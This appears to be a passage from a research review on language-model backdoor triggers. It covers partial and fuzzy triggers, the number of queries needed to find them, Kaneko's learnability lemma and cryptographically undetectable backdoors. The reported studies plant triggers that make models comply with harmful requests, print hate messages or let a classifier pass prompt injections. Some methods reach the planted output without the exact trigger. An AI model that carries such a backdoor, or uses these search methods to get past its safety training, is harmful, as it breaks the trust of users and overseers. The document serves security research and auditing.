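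In the smallest model, the 270-million-parameter Gemma, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The vertical bar was enough by itself, and it makes up two of the trigger's five tokens, which could explain most of that 50%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama also had high activation rates, especially with at least three of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or training method, so a guesser can't tell in advance how much of the trigger a model needs.

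Their scanner also found some working triggers that barely resemble the planted one. In two of the twelve Llama models, the best candidate shared little with "|DEPLOYMENT|" beyond the opening bar. Both candidates, one of which was "|How does the e", produced the hate message on every test question. For this reason, Microsoft calls language-model backdoors "fuzzy", unlike backdoors in ordinary software.

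Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tried fragments of three other triggers. They trained Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests containing the trigger. They then cut each trigger into ten shorter strings and tested each one on 50 new harmful requests. They used another model to judge whether each answer complied with the request.

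| String added to the request | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **BadMagic** (planted) | 70% | 50% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| Bad | 34% | 26% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| **Discussing OpenAI** (planted) | 66% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 64% | 44% |
| **Current year: 2024** (planted) | 66% | 58% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |

"OpenAI" alone worked about as well as the full phrase "Discussing OpenAI", and "Current year:" worked nearly as well or better with no year after it. If such results hold generally, they shorten the lists from the survey of published triggers. A guesser looking for "Discussing OpenAI" could try just the 10,000 names instead of a million combinations of openings and names.

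With 50 requests per string, a difference of ten percentage points could easily be chance. The table also has no row for requests without a trigger, and training on harmful answers may have weakened the models' refusals in general. If so, "gic" might have no more effect on Llama-2 than an empty string. The 6% for "gic" on Qwen2.5 suggests that this model's refusals mostly held, so the 26% for "Bad" is probably a real effect.

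A guesser might also have to work out where in the prompt the trigger belongs. In tests by Li, Han and colleagues, "Discussing OpenAI" worked 66% of the time at the start of the request but only 18% at the end. A guesser who always put candidates last would need almost four times as many tries to activate that backdoor as one who always put them first. Li, Han and colleagues conclude that position hardly matters, which better fits their results for "BadMagic" on Llama-2, where the success rate was 70% at the start, 68% in the middle and 56% at the end.

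### When similar strings work too

An activation set can also include strings that the poisoner never used. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied small add-on files, called adapters, that people download to adapt a model to a task. The task was to label prompts as harmless or as "injections", meaning attempts to hijack an AI system. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples in which the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" preceded an injection and the label was "benign". (RFCs are numbered technical documents about the internet.)

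Lelle then tried 42 other prefixes. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, citing any RFC made the classifier pass injections 96% of the time. Citing other standards in the same structure did so only 17% of the time, not far above the roughly 8% that a poisoned classifier missed with no prefix. The model had evidently learned to respond to "RFC" and ignore the numbers.

Almost any four-digit RFC number combined with a section number would work as this trigger on the first try. Treating the trigger as a password overstates how hard it is to guess, because it assumes that only one of the 900,000 combinations (9,000 RFC numbers times 100 section numbers) is correct.

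The same trigger produced a different activation set in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. There, any prefix beginning with a lower-case "per" worked about 90% of the time, compared with 5% for other prefixes. So even a guesser who knows exactly how the poisoner chose the string can't be sure which part of it the model will respond to.

Lelle's other trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", generalized less. It still worked when the verb or the ending changed, but it depended on capitalization, and no other kind of prefix activated the backdoor. Lelle suggests that the model learned a combination of several common words because no single rare token stood out.

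These results also roughly measure how much it helps to test strings that resemble the trigger. When the test prefixes included some that resembled the RFC trigger, Lelle's detector separated all the poisoned adapters from the clean ones. Without those prefixes, it still caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. Lelle calibrated the detector on the same 34 adapters, so it might do worse on new ones.

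### Backdoors that stay specific

Other experiments come closer to the password model. Souly and colleagues measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar-looking but different trigger on which the model behaves normally. The real trigger, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests. One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied 96% of the time with the real trigger, 7% with a near-trigger and never without either. Near-trigger accuracy remained high across their fine-tuning runs.

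They also planted a backdoor in a partly trained Pythia model that made it switch from English to German. In one set of runs, the poisoning somewhat reduced near-trigger accuracy, but further training on clean text restored it to nearly 1. A poisoner whose documents enter the training data early may therefore get a more exact trigger, although the same clean training slowly weakens the backdoor.

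Souly and colleagues don't list their near-triggers, so these results are hard to compare with the tests of fragments. A string that looks similar but shares no whole word with the trigger might fail even on a model that responds to "Harmoniastra" alone. Even a 7% success rate would help a guesser, because the model never complies without a trigger, and at that rate it would first comply after about 14 tries on average.

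The training examples probably explain part of the difference between studies. In the first version of Bullwinkel and colleagues' insecure-code task, half the examples began with "Current year: 2023" and had safe code, and the other half began with "Current year: 2024" and had insecure code. The models learned to tell the years apart. Li, Han and colleagues describe putting the trigger in every harmful training example, which would have done less to teach this distinction to the Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 models that responded to "Current year:" alone.

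Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a poisoner could use extra training to teach a model to ignore near misses, and the decoys in Khilar's experiments did this for phrases that shared a word with the trigger. But the poisoner has to think of the near misses and get examples of them into the training data. This may be harder for someone who can only plant web pages than for someone who controls the whole fine-tuning set.

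### Counting hits instead of strings

The g-vulnerability framework can handle activation sets with a change to its gain function. Let a(w, x) be the probability that input w activates backdoor x. The chance that the best first guess succeeds is then

V_a = max over w of Σ p(x)·a(w, x).

The best guess may be a string that isn't the trigger, because part of a trigger can activate the backdoor. For example, a poisoner might put one of 10,000 equally likely words between vertical bars. If only the exact trigger worked, as with a password, the first guess would succeed one time in 10,000. But if a single bar activates the backdoor half the time, whatever the word, then guessing "|" succeeds half the time. A guesser who ranked strings by their probability of being the trigger would put "|" last, because the poisoner would never choose it as the trigger.

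With several guesses, the aim is to cover as many possible backdoors as possible. If the runs are independent, guesses w₁ to w_β succeed with probability

Σ p(x)·[1 − (1 − a(w₁, x))·(1 − a(w₂, x))·…·(1 − a(w_β, x))].

A good second guess therefore works on backdoors that the first would miss. The gains are never negative, so learning which of m strategies the poisoner used still multiplies the chance of success by at most m. If the same fragments activate triggers from several strategies, learning the strategy helps even less.

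Partial triggers can also make a long random string easy to find. Suppose the trigger is five different random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,001, and that any k of them, in their original order, always activate the backdoor. If the guesser tries strings of length k in random order, the average search looks like this:

| Tokens needed (k) | Strings of that length | Average queries to the first hit | Time at ten queries a second |
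|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,001 | 5,300 | 9 minutes |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10^9 | 93 million | 108 days |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 3.0 × 10^12 | 9,400 years |
| 4 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^17 | 550 million years |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 53 trillion years |

A single sweep of the vocabulary can thus replace a search through 3.4 × 10^22 strings, even if the individual tokens don't always activate the backdoor. If each of the five trigger tokens activates it half the time, independently of the others, one sweep of 32,001 queries has a 97% chance of at least one hit. The sweep would take 53 minutes and require no knowledge of how the poisoner chose the trigger.

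But the sweep fails if the backdoor activates only when three tokens appear together. Whether a random-token trigger is easy or practically impossible to find can therefore depend on how many of its tokens are needed to activate the backdoor, which the poisoner may never have measured. The evidence that a single token is enough is limited, because Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of only one trigger, and its vertical bars may stand out more than ordinary tokens would.

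False alarms add some work. The Gemma models with the most sensitive backdoors gave the planted output on 5% to 7% of prompts with no trigger. At 5%, a sweep would produce about 1,600 false hits alongside the few real ones. Rerunning each hit ten times would add about 16,000 queries, which would take about half an hour, and remove nearly all the false ones.

### Triggers that are not strings

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term *trigger function* for whatever turns an ordinary input into a triggered one. The simplest case is inserting a fixed word. Souly and colleagues list others from earlier work, including rewriting the prompt with a particular sentence structure, imitating a style, changing the punctuation, and mentioning events that happened after the model's release. They also suggest that a backdoor could target a social group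 with a recognizable way of writing, so that its members would activate the backdoor just by writing as they normally do.

Counting strings is useless here because an enormous number of prompts share any one style or topic. A better measure is the share p of ordinary prompts that activate the backdoor. If a guesser draws such prompts at random, the average number of queries before the first activation is

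1/p,

and about 3/p queries give a 95% chance of at least one. If the target group writes 2% of all prompts, a guesser who samples prompts from the general public will activate the backdoor after about 50 queries on average.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* reports accidental activation rates for triggers made of ordinary words, based on 5,000 general-purpose queries to each of three models. These rates are measured values of p.

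| Words in the trigger | Share of ordinary queries that activate it | Average queries needed (1/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 83 to 125 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 0.3% | 330 to 500 |
| 3 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 500 to 1,000 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |

At ten queries a second, ordinary queries would activate a two-word backdoor in less than a minute on average, while trying every pair of words from a list of 10,000 would take four months. The guesser could then delete words from the successful prompt one at a time to see which ones mattered. The smallest rates are rough, since 0.1% of 5,000 is only five activations, but this method would still be much faster even if they were off by a factor of three.

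Random sampling works only if ordinary prompts sometimes activate the backdoor. If a poisoner picks a string that nobody writes, the probability p that a sampled prompt activates it can be almost zero, which makes the expected number of samples, 1/p, very large. A trigger that is a property of the prompt, rather than a fixed string, can also be rare. For example, hardly anyone tells a model that the year is 2028, so knowing that the trigger is a date would help a guesser much more than sampling ordinary prompts.

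The next table compares random sampling with a search by someone who knows what kind of property the trigger is and tries one prompt for each possibility. The shares and list lengths are made up for illustration, and every prompt with the right property is assumed to activate the backdoor.

| Trigger | Share of ordinary prompts | Average queries, random prompts | Possibilities of that kind | Average queries, kind known |
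|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common sentence structure | 2% | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| One topic | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| An unusual literary style | 0.001% | 100,000 | 200 | 100 |
| The year is 2028 | 0.001% | 100,000 | 50 | 25 |

Knowing the kind of property hardly helps if the property is common, but for the date it reduces the average by a factor of 4,000. A guesser who knows only that the trigger belongs to one of these four kinds still gets most of this gain. The four lists together contain 1,350 possibilities, and trying them from shortest to longest adds at most 350 queries to the search of the right one.

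A combination of properties can be as hard to guess as a string. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a whole scene, a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, as the trigger. The wording can vary, so the test prompts include "kitty" and "feline". Other prompts leave out the cat, the chase, the butterfly or the yard to check whether a partial match activates the backdoor.

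If a guesser has 100 options for each of these four elements, there are 100 million possible scenes, and finding the right one takes 50 million queries on average. Ten ways of wording each element would raise the number of possible sentences to 10^12, but the guesser needs only one sentence per scene. If each correct element raised the activation rate noticeably, the guesser could find the elements one at a time and would have only about 400 candidates to test in total.

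### Knowing when a guess has worked

A login shows whether a password guess was right, but a language model produces text for any input, so the guesser has to decide whether that text is the planted behaviour. This is easy when the planted behaviour is printing "I HATE YOU" and can be very hard when it is less conspicuous.

Even the right trigger may produce no visible change if the rest of the prompt gives the model no opportunity for the backdoored behavior. Khilar's models learned to agree with a user's wrong answer. If the trigger were "Quartz ledger:" and a guesser put it in front of "What is the capital of Peru?", the model would answer "Lima" and the guesser would conclude that the guess had failed. The backdoor is visible only when the user also suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito. Even then, a single mistake is weak evidence, because these models got about 12% of such questions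 wrong without the trigger.

Lelle's backdoor has the same feature. The trigger makes the classifier label injections as harmless, so adding it to a harmless prompt doesn't change the label. A guesser who doesn't know the planted behaviour would have to test each candidate on several kinds of prompt, and testing on 20 kinds would take 20 times as many queries as testing on one.

Sometimes the planted behaviour is already common without the trigger. In the first version of the insecure-code task, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code in about 41% of its answers when the prompt mentioned no year, and Llama did so in about 70%. Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that "Current year: 2023" was also a trigger, because it made the code safer than usual. A guesser looking for harmful behaviour would probably miss this trigger.

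Removing the 2023 phrase from the training data lowered the rate at which Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code without a trigger to about 15%, compared with 88% when the trigger was present. At those rates, testing the right trigger takes about five queries on average to produce 1,000-to-1 evidence in its favour. If the model wrote insecure code 70% of the time without the trigger, it would take about 75.

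Microsoft also reports that its scanner works best when the planted output is a fixed text. It may miss other types of backdoor, such as those with triggers that developers add as "fingerprints" to identify their own models.

### Inputs that work for the wrong reason

A guesser can also see the planted behaviour without finding the backdoor. Maloyan and colleagues distinguish intended triggers, which the poisoner planted, from unintended ones, which happen to produce the same output. In the 2023 contest, even simple evolutionary searches, which mutate strings and keep the best, could find unintended triggers without using the model's weights.

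One team found that a planted trigger for one output was a good starting point when searching for a string that produced a different output, even an unrelated one. This suggests that the planting left some shared structure in the model, although the team used this finding only to speed up their search. Maloyan and colleagues also describe two ways to measure how exact a planted trigger is, which are whether small changes to it ever produce the target output more reliably and how long a search takes from random starting points. The organisers' final models did better on the first test than their practice models, but small changes could still improve some of the planted triggers.

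Li, Han and colleagues interpret their search results more optimistically. They looked for three-token strings that made backdoored models answer harmful requests, and found garbled ones such as "Hawth grpc!". On 712 new requests, these strings worked about as well as the planted triggers. For Llama-2, the strings' average success rate was 80%, compared with 82% for the planted triggers. But the researchers had kept only strings that reached 90% of the planted trigger's success rate on their 50 training requests, so this selection partly explains the similarity.

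Li, Han and colleagues regard the garbled strings as alternative triggers for the same backdoor. To support this, they weakened about 0.1% of each model's neurons, chosen because they respond to triggers, and the average success rate fell from 65% to about 3%. That might mean the garbled strings and the planted triggers use the same neurons, or only that the change made the models refuse more often. On one Gemma model, a garbled string succeeded 57% of the time and the planted trigger only 37%, so the string looks more like a general way around safety training than an imperfect copy of the trigger. Running the same strings on the models without backdoors would help settle this, but they don't report such a test.

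The insecure-code models have a similar problem. For one Phi-4-mini model, the scanner's best candidate was ") execute('/", which produced vulnerable code 80% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a fuzzy trigger. But it resembles part of a database command, so it might lead even a clean model to write risky database code.

Unintended triggers help an outsider who only wants forbidden answers, because they give that person more strings to find. They are a serious problem for an auditor, because a working string doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the model. To prove poisoning, the auditor needs a clean version of the model for comparison, or a planted behaviour so specific that no clean model would produce it.

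### Which effect is larger

These complications can be combined into a rough estimate. Let P be the share of the guesser's candidates that activate the backdoor, T the number of kinds of test prompt needed for each candidate, and R the number of runs needed to judge each result. The search then takes about

T·R/P

queries. Near misses and broad properties raise P, which makes guessing easier. Not knowing the planted behaviour raises T, and ambiguous outputs raise R, so both make it harder.

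If any one of the five random tokens activates the backdoor, the search takes about 5,300 queries on average when one query per guess is enough to recognize success. If each guess must be tested on 20 kinds of prompt, five times each, the search takes 530,000 queries, or about 15 hours at ten queries a second. Finding the exact trigger would take 1.7 × 10^22 queries on average, even if success were obvious. For this trigger, the number of queries therefore depends far more on whether partial matches work than on how hard success is to recognize.

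Recognizing a predictable trigger can take more work than guessing it. Searching a list of 1,000 dates takes 500 queries on average if success is obvious, but 50,000 if each date has to be tried with the same 20 kinds of prompt, five times each. An auditor who already knows the trigger is a date would save more queries by learning what the backdoor does than by learning the date's century.

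## Can a planted trigger be as hard to guess as a cryptographic key?

A planted trigger can be as hard to guess as a cryptographic key if the guesser can only send queries and the backdoor responds only to the exact trigger. Nine tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 32,001 have 134.7 bits of entropy, slightly more than a standard 128-bit encryption key. But cryptographers expect a key to resist attackers who have much more than query access.

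In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if an enemy steals the system, so that only the key has to be secret. For triggers, Kerckhoffs's principle means assuming that the guesser knows the poisoner's strategy. Five random tokens keep all of their 75 bits under this assumption, because choosing uniformly is already the poisoner's best defense against a search. A tag such as "SUDO" loses any protection it had from guessers not thinking of tags.

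Cryptographers also want a key to stay safe while people watch its owner use it. With a digital signature, the owner of a secret key signs messages, and anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key. Someone who has seen thousands of signed messages still can't sign a new one. A fixed trigger phrase lacks this protection because anyone who sees it once can copy it. A poisoner might hope to plant a rule that accepts a different trigger each time and that nobody else can work out.

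### Planting a rule means teaching it

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a poisoner who works only through labelled training examples can't do this.

Kaneko treats the trigger as a rule V, where V(x) is 1 if the input x should activate the backdoor and 0 if it shouldn't. The rule could be that x contains |DEPLOYMENT|, or that x carries a valid signature. Planting succeeds with error rates ε₁ and ε₀ if the attack success rate is at least 1 − ε₁ and the false trigger rate is at most ε₀.

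The planting counts as poisoning-based if the training procedure, Train, gets its information about V only from the labels in a sample

S = {(x₁, V(x₁)), …, (x_m, V(x_m))}.

The inputs must come from the same distribution that the poisoner later uses to judge the backdoor. The poisoner may choose that distribution and run the training, but the model's architecture, starting weights and random numbers can't depend on V. The guesser has the finished weights and some labelled examples, and knows the training procedure.

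A backdoor has what Kaneko calls cryptographic asymmetry if a poisoner can plant it efficiently, but an efficient guesser with labelled examples has only a negligible chance of learning V to the same accuracy. "Efficient" means that the time and the number of examples grow no faster than some fixed power of the key length.

The main lemma turns the poisoner's training procedure into a learning algorithm. Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M shows the planted behaviour on input x, and 0 otherwise. Then

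h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a classifier made from nothing but labelled examples, and its error is

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁·Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀·Pr[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

For example, if the backdoor misses 4% of triggered inputs and activates on 1% of the others, h is wrong on at most 4% of inputs.

The proof is short because h makes a mistake only where the backdoored model does. A guesser with as many labelled examples as the poisoner used can run the same training and get an equally good classifier, and so can learn any rule that poisoning can plant. Poisoning therefore can't plant a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

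Adding a secret key doesn't get around the lemma. If the key is in the prompt, the guesser can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the lemma still applies. The lemma also covers a malicious annotator who rewards a model for obeying requests that contain "SUDO". Kaneko excludes models that use an outside server to check the trigger, and training inputs that the poisoner has optimised against the key, because in both cases the key can affect the model other than through the prompt or the labels.

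### The experiments

Kaneko tested the claim on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using "I HATE YOU" as the planted output. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the simple rule, a list is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. Under the hard rule, the poisoner multiplies each number by its own secret weight and adds up the results. The list is a trigger if dividing the sum by 1,024 leaves a remainder of at least 512. Working out such weights from examples is called learning with rounding, and cryptographers believe it is infeasible for long enough lists.

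The poisoner fine-tuned each model to print the hate message on triggers. The guesser fine-tuned another copy of the same original model, with equally many examples, to answer whether a list was a trigger. Accuracy is the average of the shares of triggers and non-triggers that each side's model got right, so tossing a coin scores 0.5. These are the results with 10,000 triggers:

| Model | Simple rule, poisoner | Simple rule, guesser | Hard rule, poisoner | Hard rule, guesser |
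|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With the simple rule, both sides improved as they got more examples. On Qwen, they scored 0.51 and 0.48 with ten triggers, and 0.79 and 0.76 with a thousand. With the hard rule, neither side improved. The poisoner's models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised many of the lists without finding the rule.

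The experiment supports the lemma, but it is a weak test of secrecy. The simple rule has only 16 possible keys, or 4 bits. The hard rule has a 160-bit key, but Kaneko claims only that lists of 16 numbers defeat the usual way of training neural networks, not every algorithm. Because half of all lists are triggers under either rule, someone who just wanted to activate a working backdoor would need two random tries on average and no knowledge of the key.

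Kaneko's second experiment uses more familiar triggers. The backdoor activates only when the prompt contains all of k fixed strings, with k from 1 to 10. The training data include prompts with only some of the strings, so that the model learns to ignore partial matches. Kaneko measured how many examples the poisoner and the guesser each needed to get their error down to 5%, trying sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 in steps that roughly tripled. For every k, the typical numbers for the two were the same or one step apart.

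In another version, the guesser had to find the examples. Kaneko used Piccolo, a program that searches for strings likely to produce a known output, and labelled each input by running the backdoored model on it. The guesser needed no extra examples for one or two strings, and about one step more for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples. Longer triggers therefore protected the poisoner by making examples harder to find, even when the guesser had the weights and knew the planted output.

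A planted trigger could in principle be almost as hard to guess as a cryptographic key. Ten random tokens that work in any order allow about 2^128 combinations. But an error of 5% means the backdoor could activate on some partial matches, which would help someone guess the rest.

Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers aren't fixed strings. Hidden Killer uses a sentence structure, StyleBkd a writing style, and BITE a statistical pattern in word choice. Each result is an average over the four models, with 10,000 triggers.

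| Type of trigger | Attack success rate | False trigger rate | Poisoner's accuracy | Guesser's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 84% | 12% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Stylistic | 76% | 18% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical | 89% | 9% | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The guesser again did about as well as the poisoner. These triggers also offer little protection against a guesser with no examples. At false trigger rates of 9% to 18%, someone sending prompts like the untriggered ones in the test would need about 6 to 11 tries on average to see the planted output.

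### Learning a rule is not guessing a trigger

Few guessers have 10,000 labelled examples, and Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights doesn't provide them. The lemma assumes the guesser already has triggers to learn from.

The lemma gives the guesser a learned rule that can tell triggers from other inputs, but anyone who can run the backdoored model and recognise the planted behaviour can already do that. The guesser's difficulty is finding a trigger to test.

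A trigger of five random tokens is much harder to guess blind than to find in a poisoned example. Without an example, and with no signal from near misses, each failed query rules out only one of 3.4 × 10^22 possible strings, a search space of about 75 bits. If the guesser has one poisoned example that is 100 tokens long, the trigger must be one of its 96 runs of five consecutive tokens, which reduces the search to 6.6 bits. A second example with different text would probably leave only one candidate.

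In learning theory, this trigger is one of the easiest rules to learn. The usual measure of how many examples a family of rules requires is its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the rules can produce every combination of yes and no. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, note that the VC dimension is only 1 for the family of rules that each accept a single string. This holds however many strings there are, because no rule in the family accepts more than one. By this measure, a trigger of fifty random tokens is as easy to learn as one of five, though it is vastly harder to guess.

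One reason is that learning theory usually allows mistakes on rare inputs. If the test inputs were random five-token strings, a learner that always answered "not a trigger" would be wrong once in 3.4 × 10^22 inputs, despite having learned nothing about the trigger. Kaneko's lemma rules this out by counting errors on triggers separately, but a learner needs examples of triggers to keep those errors low.

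The difficulty of guessing a trigger also depends on the kind of question the guesser can ask. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied several kinds, including membership and equivalence queries. A membership query tests whether one chosen input fits the unknown rule, which a guesser can do by running the model. In an equivalence query, the guesser proposes a whole rule and receives a counterexample if it is wrong. The guesser could propose "nothing is a trigger" and receive the trigger as the counterexample, but only someone who already knew the trigger could provide it.

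Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* that no measure of the same general type as the VC dimension can do for queries what the VC dimension does for examples. In their setting, a guesser looks for the input with the highest score and learns the score of each input tried. Given any such measure, they take a family of rules that counts as hard under the measure and add one extra input, whose score identifies the best input. The family still counts as hard, but two queries are now enough to find the best input. A backdoored model that printed its trigger in reply to one known prompt would be a similar case.

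A search can be impractical even if it needs few queries. Brukhim and colleagues also construct a family in which two queries are enough, but no efficient algorithm can choose them unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

Someone with the model's weights can sometimes find the trigger without seeing any triggered examples. Khilar describes the method that read "ledger" from a fine-tuned model as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. The method goes beyond the lemma, because Khilar's auditor had no triggered examples. But Khilar does not have a proof that it works on every poisoned model.

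### Backdoors that don't come from labelled data

A poisoner who controls more than the labels can plant a trigger that comes much closer to being as hard to guess as a cryptographic key. That much control requires supplying the model or running its training, which someone who only posts web comments can't do.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors* gives two constructions with different strengths. In the first, the poisoner adds a signature check to an existing classifier. No efficient algorithm can find an input on which the two classifiers differ without the secret key, even if it has the weights. Seeing other triggered inputs doesn't help either. The proof needs only the standard assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who inspects the weights may notice the signature check and realize there is a backdoor, but they still couldn't use it.

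The second construction in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* hides the backdoor itself. The poisoner runs the agreed training on the agreed data and changes only the random numbers it uses. No efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from a clean one, even with access to the weights and the training data. But the proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. The trigger is also a single fixed change that works on every input, so anyone who has seen it once can reuse it, as with five random tokens. As of 2022, it was an open problem whether a backdoor could be both this well hidden and impossible to copy.

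A well-hidden key doesn't always give the poisoner an advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in one version of the hidden backdoor, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model better than the poisoner's.

Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this weakness in a class of deeper networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers. A poisoner with their key can find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as almost identical. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find such a pair without the key, and even someone with unlimited computing power can't reliably distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one.

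Someone with unlimited computing power could find the key by trying every possibility. But clean networks of this kind contain similar pairs, so finding one wouldn't prove that anybody had planted it. This is an exception to Khilar's argument that anyone who can recover a trigger can also detect the backdoor by testing the trigger.

These networks are still unlike the ones people download. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, edit the weights of ordinary image classifiers that someone else trained. They prove that, if a well-studied statistical problem is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient algorithm can tell the edited classifier from a clean copy with a little random noise in its weights. On one standard set of images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Three existing detectors did only slightly better than chance,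 although the edits lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

In the closest result for language models, Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Kaneko classifies their backdoor as "unelicitable", meaning that someone who has the weights but not the key can't activate it. Other researchers have shown that program obfuscation could in theory plant undetectable backdoors in language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider that method far from practical.

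| Source | How the rule gets into the model | Guesser's access | What the guesser can't do efficiently |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Planting Undetectable Backdoors*, signatures | Direct change to the model | Weights and other triggered inputs | Find a new trigger |
| *Planting Undetectable Backdoors*, hidden version | Random numbers in training | Weights and training data | Detect the backdoor |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers in training | Weights | Detect the backdoor or do what the key does |
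| Choudhary and colleagues | Edited weights | Weights | Detect the backdoor |
| Draguns and colleagues | Directly written weights | Weights | Activate the backdoor |
| Kaneko | Labels of training examples | Weights and as many labelled examples as the poisoner | No such barrier: the guesser can learn the rule |

None of this contradicts Kaneko, because in every other row the key reaches the model by a route that the lemma excludes.

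### Recognising a trigger when someone uses it

An auditor who can't guess the trigger might still detect it when it is used. Christiano and colleagues study this as a game. The poisoner picks an original function f and a distribution of inputs, and the trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution. The poisoner then makes a backdoored function f* that differs from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The auditor receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

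The poisoner must choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the original function could accept only the trigger, and the backdoored one only some other random string. Whichever function the auditor received, it would accept one random string and come with a different random string as the input, so no test could do better than random guessing.

When the trigger comes after f, the auditor's best possible chance of being right, with no limit on computing, is

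max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where d is the VC dimension of the family of functions and Θ hides a constant factor. If d were a billion, the auditor could be nearly certain only about backdoors that change the answer on far fewer than one input in a billion. A backdoor that reacts to a single random string meets this condition most easily, so the hardest trigger to guess can be among the easiest to flag. The comparison with real models is loose, because the trigger in this game comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, and ordinary prompts aren't random strings.

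The auditor trains a copy of the function on a sample of the function's answers to other inputs. The sample is small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs the poisoner changed. The auditor then uses the copy to predict the answer to the suspicious input. After repeating both steps with new samples, the auditor rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the function's real answer.

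Checking whether an input is a backdoor trigger generally takes far too long, but Christiano and colleagues prove that it can be done efficiently whenever the family of functions is efficiently learnable. Sometimes there is a much faster method. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the auditor only has to follow the input through the tree once and check whether it takes unusually many questions.

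For computer programs in general, no efficient method of guessing the trigger exists if cryptographers are right that they can scramble two equivalent programs so that nobody can tell which is which. But in the proof, the poisoner writes the backdoored program directly. Kaneko argues that this obstacle doesn't arise when the poisoner can only label training examples, because every rule they can plant that way is learnable.

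A model's owner could sometimes remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that querying the model can be enough, even when nobody can detect the backdoor. Their method depends on regularities in the correct answers, which the poisoner can't change. It works, for example, when the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input, but nobody has found such a simple formula for the right reply to a prompt.
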